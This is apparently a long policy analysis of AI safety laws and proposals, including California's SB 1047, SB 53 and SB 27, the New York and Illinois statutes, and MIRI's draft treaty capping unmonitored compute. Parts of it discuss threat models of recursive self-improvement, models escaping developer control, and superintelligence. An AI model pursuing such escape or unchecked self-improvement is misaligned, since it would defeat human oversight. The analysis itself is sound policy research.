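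But many small developers build on models that large companies give away. SB 1047 would have required a company to decide, before publishing a model's weights, whether somebody could use the model to cause mass harm. If its lawyers advised against the release, start-ups and students would have lost a model they could not have trained themselves. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in an August 2024 essay that the bill would hurt academic research, small companies and open-source projects.

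Supporters replied in their guide that developers could still publish a covered model after testing it. The final text also limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, which excluded models on other people's computers. Li was right that small developers depend on large ones, but the bill would have blocked an open release only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone who wants such a model published anyway has to argue that access to it is worth that risk.

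Other critics objected to the compute threshold itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research has found models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe. Supporters intended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on such proxies, but they think this one began to fail almost immediately. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below the threshold.

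Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model. His warning about small models is a reason to regulate more of the start-ups that opposed the bill. He did not name a small model that worried him or propose another threshold.

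### Advice against both obvious tests

Newsom then asked three academics, including Li, to lead a study of how California should regulate AI. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues call general thresholds based on developer size "generally undesirable". DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could also look small by number of employees, while a huge company in another industry would look large even if it was only experimenting with AI.

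They don't trust training compute by itself either, partly because it doesn't reflect how many people use a model. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use it, if at all, as a first filter.

Bommasani and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to check whether a law covers a company. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide this for themselves. The rule met with widespread "null compliance", meaning that companies concluded it required nothing of them.

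They mainly advise choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. To protect start-ups, lawmakers might exempt companies with low revenue or few employees. To prevent the misuse of a dangerous ability, they might instead base the threshold on how models perform in tests of that ability. By that reasoning, a revenue threshold distributes the cost of regulation but is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

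### SB 53's two tiers

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and drops the cost condition. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a general-purpose model above that threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting any company that controls it or that it controls.

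| Subject | Anyone above 10^26 FLOP | Those with revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model | Publish its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to make contact | Also summarise the risk assessments and any outside evaluators' part in them |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write one, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from using models inside the company | No duty | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
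| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be badly hurt | The same |
| Employees who warn of catastrophic risk | Don't silence or punish them | Also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company |
| Fines | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. It doesn't forbid the release of any model, and it sets no standard for the safety framework. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The state can't fine a developer whose revenue is below the threshold, even for hiding an incident, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

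The legislature acknowledged that the exemption might not last. It wrote in the law's findings that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need more legislation. Newsom had cited much the same concern when he vetoed SB 1047, but he signed a law that requires even less of small developers. Exempting them is easier to defend in a law that mostly collects information than it would be in a ban.

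California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers they cover. It can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a definition that changes with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages frontier AI risks for years.

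Besides exempting small developers, SB 53 calls for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to chips if the state funds it. SB 1047 included the same idea. A researcher who can't afford a large training run would gain more from a share of such a cluster than from being allowed to do a large run without filing reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature at first chose a spending test. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 covered developers who spent more than $100 million on computing and set penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025). According to the same article, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that tests based on computing costs could label harmless systems as risky and overlook smaller models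 with real risks.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on terms that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The amendment became law in March 2026, and New York now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan point to two remaining differences: California protects whistleblowers, and New York gives developers less time to report an incident. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

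Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, but only for large frontier developers, according to a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. This restores one of SB 1047's stricter duties without placing it on developers below the revenue line. The auditors check whether a developer follows its own policies (Fortune, 2026), so a company that promised very little could pass.

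The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the laws have nearly identical definitions and that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the start-up advocacy group Engine, objects that a standard built around the largest models still affects the start-ups that build on them. Critics made the same objection to SB 1047, but it is weaker here because none of these laws holds a developer responsible for what others do with its published weights.

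### The case for judging the company

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault (2025) of Andreessen Horowitz argue that laws should apply to developers based on their revenue. They reason that a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, whereas one with an expensive model may have spent all its money on the model. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that profits when young companies grow, so it has an obvious interest in a test that would exempt most of them.

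They also think that nobody can say what a model cost, because one company may do the pre-training, another the fine-tuning and a third the reinforcement learning. Their example is a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled onto one of Meta's. The last training run probably cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind it at both companies might come to $1 billion. This is a good argument against a vague cost test. SB 1047's test was more precise, since it counted only the cost of the computing used in training and left out salaries and other research spending.

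They consider a revenue threshold of $5 million, from a Colorado proposal, too low, and think $100 billion, from a Texas one, would probably still separate start-ups from large companies. But when they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned far less than $100 billion a year. A law with that threshold would have regulated Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the three companies that had built the most models above the European line.

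Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to regulate companies, but for a different reason. They wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, before Ball took a job in the White House; he has since moved to OpenAI. They think many of the worst risks don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A law that regulates models one by one would miss all of these risks.

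They compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they watch a whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run. The proposal is to watch the whole company in the same way when an AI developer spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The developer would report regularly on new abilities and dangers, and no one would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one.

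A spending test would catch companies that a revenue test misses. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion in September 2024 before it had a product. A revenue test exempts such a company for as long as it has nothing to sell, even if it is close to building the most capable AI in the world. A revenue test can also take effect late. A start-up that earns its first $2 billion this year won't count as large under SB 53 until next January, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's test includes what a company plans to spend this year.

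Spending is harder to audit than revenue, though. Companies already report their revenue to tax officials, but they would have to work out for themselves how much they spent on "covered" AI research. Many use the same chips and engineers for both training and serving customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a cruder trick, dividing a company's research among several subsidiaries. They answer that courts and bank regulators know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few developers are at the frontier that cheating would be easy to spot. This is convincing for a company that spends $10 billion but less so for one that says it spent $950 million.

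The most serious objection to both kinds of developer threshold is that a company with little money might build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise it themselves, writing that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer". Strict rules on owning and using powerful models, they argue, would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would instead spend heavily on making vital infrastructure harder to attack, and they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

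### Four developers under each test

Four invented developers show how much depends on the choice of test:

- A hobbyist fine-tunes a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, as in the European example, for about $23 on a rented H100.
- A university trains small models on 16 H100s. It takes in $3 billion a year, mostly from tuition, grants and a hospital.
- A start-up has raised $2 billion and has no revenue. It spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and is training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $280 million.
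- A large laboratory earns $10 billion a year, spends several billion on research and has trained a model the size of Grok 4.

The last two columns apply a revenue test and a spending test without any compute threshold.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| University | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
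| Start-up | All duties | Lower tier, no fines | Exempt | Covered |
| Large laboratory | All duties | Both tiers | Covered | Covered |

The hobbyist is exempt under every test except possibly SB 53's. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, and it counts the original training run toward a fine-tuned model's total. If a company released the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hobbyist's $23 version would also exceed the threshold. The hobbyist would probably still be exempt, because a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing. On this reading, a company that spent $70 million on further training of the same model would also be exempt, though SB 1047 would have made it a developer.

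The university would need 500 years to reach 10^26 FLOP on its own cluster. If a donor gave it enough computing to do so, SB 1047 would have counted the gift as if the university had paid for it, because the bill priced computing at market rates. But the bill defined a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. It would have covered a private university like Stanford, while the state-run University of California could have argued that it was not covered. Under SB 53, the university's hospital and tuition income would probably put it in the upper tier, with more duties than a start-up that has $2 billion to spend on AI.

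The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 affects the start-up most. SB 1047 would have required it to have a safety protocol before it began training, a requirement SB 53 doesn't impose. If the start-up uses the model only for its own research, it doesn't have to publish the short report either. It must still report critical safety incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but the state can't fine it for failing to report. People who fear a secret project should find this exemption more troubling than anything the law allows a hobbyist to do.

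Even large laboratories can escape part of SB 53. The law requires reports only on models above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic says this leaves out most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so California did not require the company to publish safety information about them. A test based on research spending could cover every model a large laboratory makes, however little computing it takes, and would still exempt hobbyists and universities.

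## The bills of late 2026 to slow frontier laboratories

California's legislature is considering SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill uses research spending to decide which developers to restrict. SB 53 mostly makes developers publish information, whereas SB 27 would limit how fast the largest of them can improve their models, which supporters call "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing, which means choosing a speed, from a pause, but complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve.

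### What SB 27 would limit

Becker's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems until people can no longer control the result. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027:

- **Research cap:** A developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
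- **Deployment lag:** For a set time after last changing a model's weights, a developer could train it, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research.

Both limits apply only to "very large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, and have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

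The bill still does not specify the percentage for the cap, the length of the lag or the percentage of worldwide revenue used to set the maximum fine. The fine could reach $1 million or that share of revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation on each day.

In August, *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggested numbers that might fill the blanks. Developers might have to use 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The paper also suggested a lag of nine months. Five per cent of the Colossus 2 data centre's yearly computing capacity is about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Even a severe cap would therefore let the owner of such a data centre train a very large model every year, though with few chips left for experiments.

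From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they use their chips and what their models can do. Independent checks of those reports would not begin until October 2028, a year and a half after the cap.

Developers could also choose how to count their operations. Suppose a company uses half its H100s for research with 16-bit numbers and half to serve customers with 8-bit numbers. The chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so research accounts for only a third of the company's operations. The company could then claim to comply with a 33% cap while using half its chips for research.

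### Research with small models

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They think the bill might, quite optimistically, gain about a year for safety research and for stricter national and international rules. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining the two limits because a cap slows research at once, while a lag has more effect over the long term.

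Lifland and colleagues' main objection to SB 27 is that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, whoever owns them. A large company could get around the lag by training a new model just below that threshold and using it for its research. They think methods have probably improved enough for such a model to beat the larger but older ones that a lag of several months would allow.

As a rough check, the table uses the improvement rates cited earlier to estimate how long it would be before a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match an older, larger one. The last column uses the tenfold annual gain that Amodei thinks possible.

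| Older model's training compute | Doubling every nine months | Fourfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30 months | 20 months | 12 months |

With a nine-month lag, a small new model could replace an old one trained with twice the threshold at any of these rates, but could replace one trained with five times the threshold only at the fastest rate. The objection is therefore strongest if the older models were not far above the threshold. That may often be the case, since Anthropic disclosed that many of its 2026 models took much less than 10^26 FLOP. Distillation from a model the company is already allowed to use could help small models catch up even sooner. A longer lag would slow research more, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to switch to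 small models.

The exemption might also weaken the cap. Much of a laboratory's research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs, and many of those experiments can use small models. If those experiments don't count as frontier research, a developer could report a low share while continuing much of its work. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

### Research by small developers

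A large developer could also let others do the restricted work. Start-ups not covered by the bill could use the developer's newest model for AI research, with no lag, and their work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the developer.

Under the bill's $1 billion limit, a developer could train a model the size of Grok 4 for about $490 million, spend another $500 million on researchers and experiments, and remain outside the bill. Research on models below 10^25 FLOP doesn't count towards the limit. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies could use this exemption to avoid the cap at little cost.

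Lawmakers could deal with much of the problem by restricting what large developers buy, instead of covering more start-ups. In its August proposals, AI Futures Project suggested that large developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors with wide access to the company would check this, and whistleblower protections would help. A start-up could then do its own research without filing anything, but OpenAI couldn't pay it to do research for OpenAI. A large company could still use a method that a start-up had published, and a law to prevent that would have to restrict publication.

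### Small models and small developers

Both gaps come from assuming that an exemption for small models and an exemption for small developers protect the same people. The first covers anyone who trains or uses a small model, including a company with a million chips. The second covers people with little money, including any who manage to train a large model. The table shows the effects of each exemption alone and of both together, as in SB 27's cap and lag.

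| Project | Small models exempt | Small developers exempt | Both exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist fine-tunes a 27-billion-parameter model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| A start-up spends $600 million on research and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| A large laboratory automates its research with a model just below 10^25 FLOP | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| A large laboratory automates its research with a model above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |

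The hobbyist is exempt in every column of the table. Lawmakers could therefore end the small-model exemption for the largest developers without affecting anyone who works at home, at a university or in an ordinary start-up. The exemption for small developers is harder to judge, because it protects the people that supporters of home-run AI care about but also lets the start-up in the second row do research that the bill treats as too dangerous for Google.

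According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. At $2 an hour for an H100, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek V3. A large laboratory could not escape the bill by keeping each model just below 10^25 FLOP, and a hobbyist would spend far too little to be covered.

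SB 27 could use the same idea by counting all of a developer's general-purpose AI research towards the $1 billion, regardless of model size. If the bill kept the condition that the developer has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP, it would still leave out, for example, a carmaker with a large budget for driving software.

### AB 1 and the proposed moratorium

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on the same day as SB 27. Mowshowitz explains in *RTFB* (2026) that AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 and lower that law's model threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Developers would have to assess severe dangers, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally or releasing it. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the state would assign independent evaluators to large frontier developers, and the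 Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

Lowering the threshold would bring in developers with much smaller budgets, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26. It would also bring in large companies' models that SB 53 misses, including any recent Claude model between the two thresholds. But the evaluators would go only to large frontier developers, which SB 53 defines as those with more than $500 million in revenue. If AB 1 keeps that definition, a start-up that trained one model at the threshold would have new duties but would not have a state evaluator in its office.

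AB 1 could also make SB 53's unclear treatment of fine-tuning matter to more people. Llama 3.1 405B is below SB 53's threshold but above AB 1's. If the wording stays the same, someone who spent $50 fine-tuning it would have a model above AB 1's threshold, but probably wouldn't count as a frontier developer. Bauer-Kahan could remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying that someone else's earlier training doesn't count against the person who fine-tunes.

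SB 11 would go further than either bill. Mowshowitz calls it "an outright moratorium". Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) apparently describes the same bill, which it attributes to Senator Jerry McNerney and says would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. The article mentions no minimum size. A pause needs a minimum size more than a reporting rule does, because a student who asks an AI agent to improve the training code for a tiny model is literally using AI to improve AI. A ban that covered the student would be almost impossible to enforce without watching private computers, but a ban limited to large clusters would miss any good method found on a small one.

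All three bills are at the earliest stage, and the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Focal News reports in *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) that Governor Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, have both expressed support for new measures. Their support does not commit either of them to signing SB 27. Lifland and colleagues say a start in April would be very fast for a legislature and could still be too late. One member of their group thinks there is about an even chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May.

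### The federal quarrel over 10^25

Congress may settle the matter before California does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a federal law on frontier laboratories, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, a third or less of the nine months that AI Futures Project suggested. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposals concern the frontier laboratories, so the number of other developers affected would depend on how the law defines a frontier laboratory.

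David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover too many developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he attacked such a threshold on 30 November, after Amodei's appeal. He said it was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. In his view, smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for more advanced systems, an expense the largest companies could bear more easily.

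Sacks probably overstates the gap. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 50 times as much computing as the proposed threshold, and most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times as much. Some unreleased models may well have used 10^27 operations, but a company doesn't need a run that large to reach the frontier.

Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. Becker told reporters that the cost of independent evaluation under SB 27 was still unknown. If it were $5 million a year, for example, it would equal 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget, but more than a third of the price of a 10^25 training run. A start-up that could barely afford the run might give it up. Independent developers are less likely to be affected directly, because none is known to have trained a model that large.

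Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would answer much of this complaint, since few start-ups can spend $140 million on one training run. But it would also exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models, as SB 53 does, which are among the models such a law is meant to cover. It would be better to keep the model threshold at 10^25 FLOP and add a test of the developer's spending. Small companies could then train at that scale without paying for evaluators, and large ones couldn't avoid the law by training more efficiently.

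Congress might also prevent California from deciding which AI projects to restrict and which to exempt. A bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years after it passed. Nobody has formally introduced it. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development.

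Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would override some state laws too, including those on outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, to stop a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

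Critics compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's version, evaluators would need no licence and the laboratory could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

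### Whether the largest firms gain

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by raising smaller competitors' costs. SB 27's cap and lag, however, would restrict only companies that spend more than $1 billion. Mowshowitz similarly defends both California bills against the charge, saying that they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

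The reply is convincing for start-ups. During the lag, a start-up could buy access to a laboratory's newest model and use it for AI research while the laboratory could not. But start-ups would lose this advantage if the laboratory refused to sell its model for that purpose or gave such users worse answers, as Anthropic's abandoned policy allowed. A legislature that wants small developers to benefit from the lag should forbid both practices, except where the research is dangerous.

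The leading companies could still gain from a shared limit. Each may want to slow down but fear that the others won't, and a law would protect a cautious company from losing customers to a reckless one. The public would benefit too if the danger is real, but it could end up worse off if the companies secured a mild limit and used it to block stricter ones. Anthropic's draft combines weak evaluators with a ban on tougher state rules, which is better evidence of that problem than any burden on start-ups.

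A percentage cap on computing also has an advantage for people who distrust governments. AI Futures Project notes that it would apply to all frontier companies equally, so officials could not easily use it to punish a company they disliked. Letting officials or their chosen experts judge each company's risk would be more flexible but easier to abuse.

SB 27 could most plausibly protect the leaders by holding back a challenger that grows large enough for the bill to cover. Suppose the cap is 30%, and two covered developers have 100,000 chips each. One is an established company that uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research. The other is a newer rival that has few customers and uses 95,000 for research.

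| Developer | Research chips before the cap | Research chips allowed | Chips to move to other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 40,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Rival with few customers | 95,000 | 30,000 | 65,000 |

The established company can sell more of its existing service, but the rival has no customers, so it must leave chips idle or rent them out, possibly to a start-up that the bill doesn't cover. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, like Safe Superintelligence in 2024, would face this choice soon after its spending passed the limit.

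Becker could reduce the problem by exempting every covered developer's first $1 billion of research from the cap. A challenger would then lose nothing when it crossed the threshold, and the exemption would make little difference to a company that spends $20 billion. People who fear loss of control might reasonably reject the change, because it would let several well-funded companies do more of the research the bill is meant to slow.

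## The draft treaty that would cap unmonitored clusters at 16 chips

SB 27 would let a start-up below its spending limit train a model the size of Grok 4. The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would forbid anyone, including governments, to use more than a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute on one model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to prevent it until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

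### What people could still do

The treaty sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or permission |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Show inspectors the code and data, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned, though the treaty's technical body may authorise safety tests and specialised work such as self-driving cars or medicine |
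| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The last rule exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no government can stop people from running those models, so they try only to prevent large modifications.

Under a separate rule for hardware, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. The owner would keep the chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Smaller clusters could stay where they are, unmonitored.

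The next table applies the training rules to projects described earlier, assuming the models people fine-tuned were older than the treaty. The figures for DeepScaleR and R1 are rough conversions from cost and chip time.

| Project | Estimated FLOP | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's fine-tuning of a 27-billion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10^19 | Free |
| DeepScaleR, the $4,500 reasoning model | 3 × 10^21 | Free |
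| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek's extra training to turn V3 into R1 | 2 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Olmo 3.1, from a nonprofit | 1.2 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Apertus, from Swiss public institutions | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned |

The hobbyist could repeat that fine-tuning job 600 times before reaching even the monitored range. People at home could also keep running any model they had already downloaded, however much computing it took to train. Nonprofits, universities and small companies would lose much more. People who fear concentrated power want to encourage public alternatives to the big companies, such as Olmo and Apertus, but the treaty would stop those models' developers from training a successor of the same size.

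Even if the two volunteer projects were approved, their contributors would have to move their chips into monitored facilities, because the treaty counts machines that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are.

### How long 16 chips would take

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

They would reach the two main thresholds after

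10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days, and

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

A university laboratory with exactly 16 chips could use them for any run of up to two and a half weeks. A longer run would need approval, and a 17th chip would bring the whole cluster under monitoring.

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and faster 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a patient owner could reach the banned level before the chips wore out. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a two-year run unprecedentedly long and says somebody might detect it.

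The 16-chip limit is a compromise. Very few individuals own that many H100s, and a few old games consoles would not exceed it. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find, but Scher and colleagues think governments might have to reduce the limit to eight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is already twice the number the book called clearly safe.

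### Reasons for setting the lines so low

Like Heim and Koessler, MIRI uses computing power as a stand-in for what a model can do, because nobody can test a model before it exists. But nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would take. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

The image is a good argument for stopping, but it doesn't help much in choosing a particular number. It would support a limit of 10^23 as well as 10^24, or a ban on training altogether. MIRI says it isn't tied to its figures, and it has two more practical reasons for choosing them.

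Delay is one reason the 10^24 FLOP line is less severe than it looked in 2025. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one or two years after publication, and it cites research finding that the computing needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. After two years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one that had taken 9 × 10^24, which is more than DeepSeek used for R1.

Frontier models also seemed close to some dangerous abilities already. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI thought it plausible that AI would do frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years.

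MIRI admits that its numbers involve two gambles, first that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build a superintelligence with the methods people had before the treaty, and second that 10^22 FLOP isn't enough even with methods that somebody develops illegally afterwards. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, the first gamble could fail with a method as efficient as the brain, and the second with one sixty times more efficient. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from finding such methods.

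### Research that no hardware limit would catch

The treaty would restrict research on four subjects: general training methods that would greatly increase capability or cut the computing needed, ways to spread training across places that inspectors don't monitor, better AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Its technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to prohibit. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

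Suppose a programmer with a gaming PC finds a way to train language models with a tenth of the usual computing. The experiments use tiny models and stay far below 10^22 FLOP, so the programmer has broken no limit on training or hardware. But if the method works on larger models, a university cluster could do in six months what used to take it five years. The treaty would probably count this as prohibited research. The programmer could not publish the method, teach it or help anyone else develop it, and would face penalties for continuing. People who made such a discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel.

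The treaty's research limits are its greatest intrusion on people working at home. The treaty includes them because a hardware limit is useless if anyone can publish a method that gets around it. Scher and colleagues say that without research limits, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

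The restrictions could extend well beyond language models. Scher and colleagues say the treaty might later cover brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and symbolic AI if they seemed likely to produce superintelligence. Goertzel's Hyperon combines ideas from all three. The treaty's technical body would have reason to worry about Hyperon because it needs only modest hardware, which Goertzel gives as a reason not to bother regulating it.

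Enforcement would work best on professionals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But about 8 million people used Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in April 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on a new kind of AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers. They rely partly on most researchers wanting to stay within the law and keep their jobs. Those motives would slow the field but wouldn't stop a determined amateur.

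Not all of the precedents for the draft treaty are encouraging. American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside government. The courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided the question.

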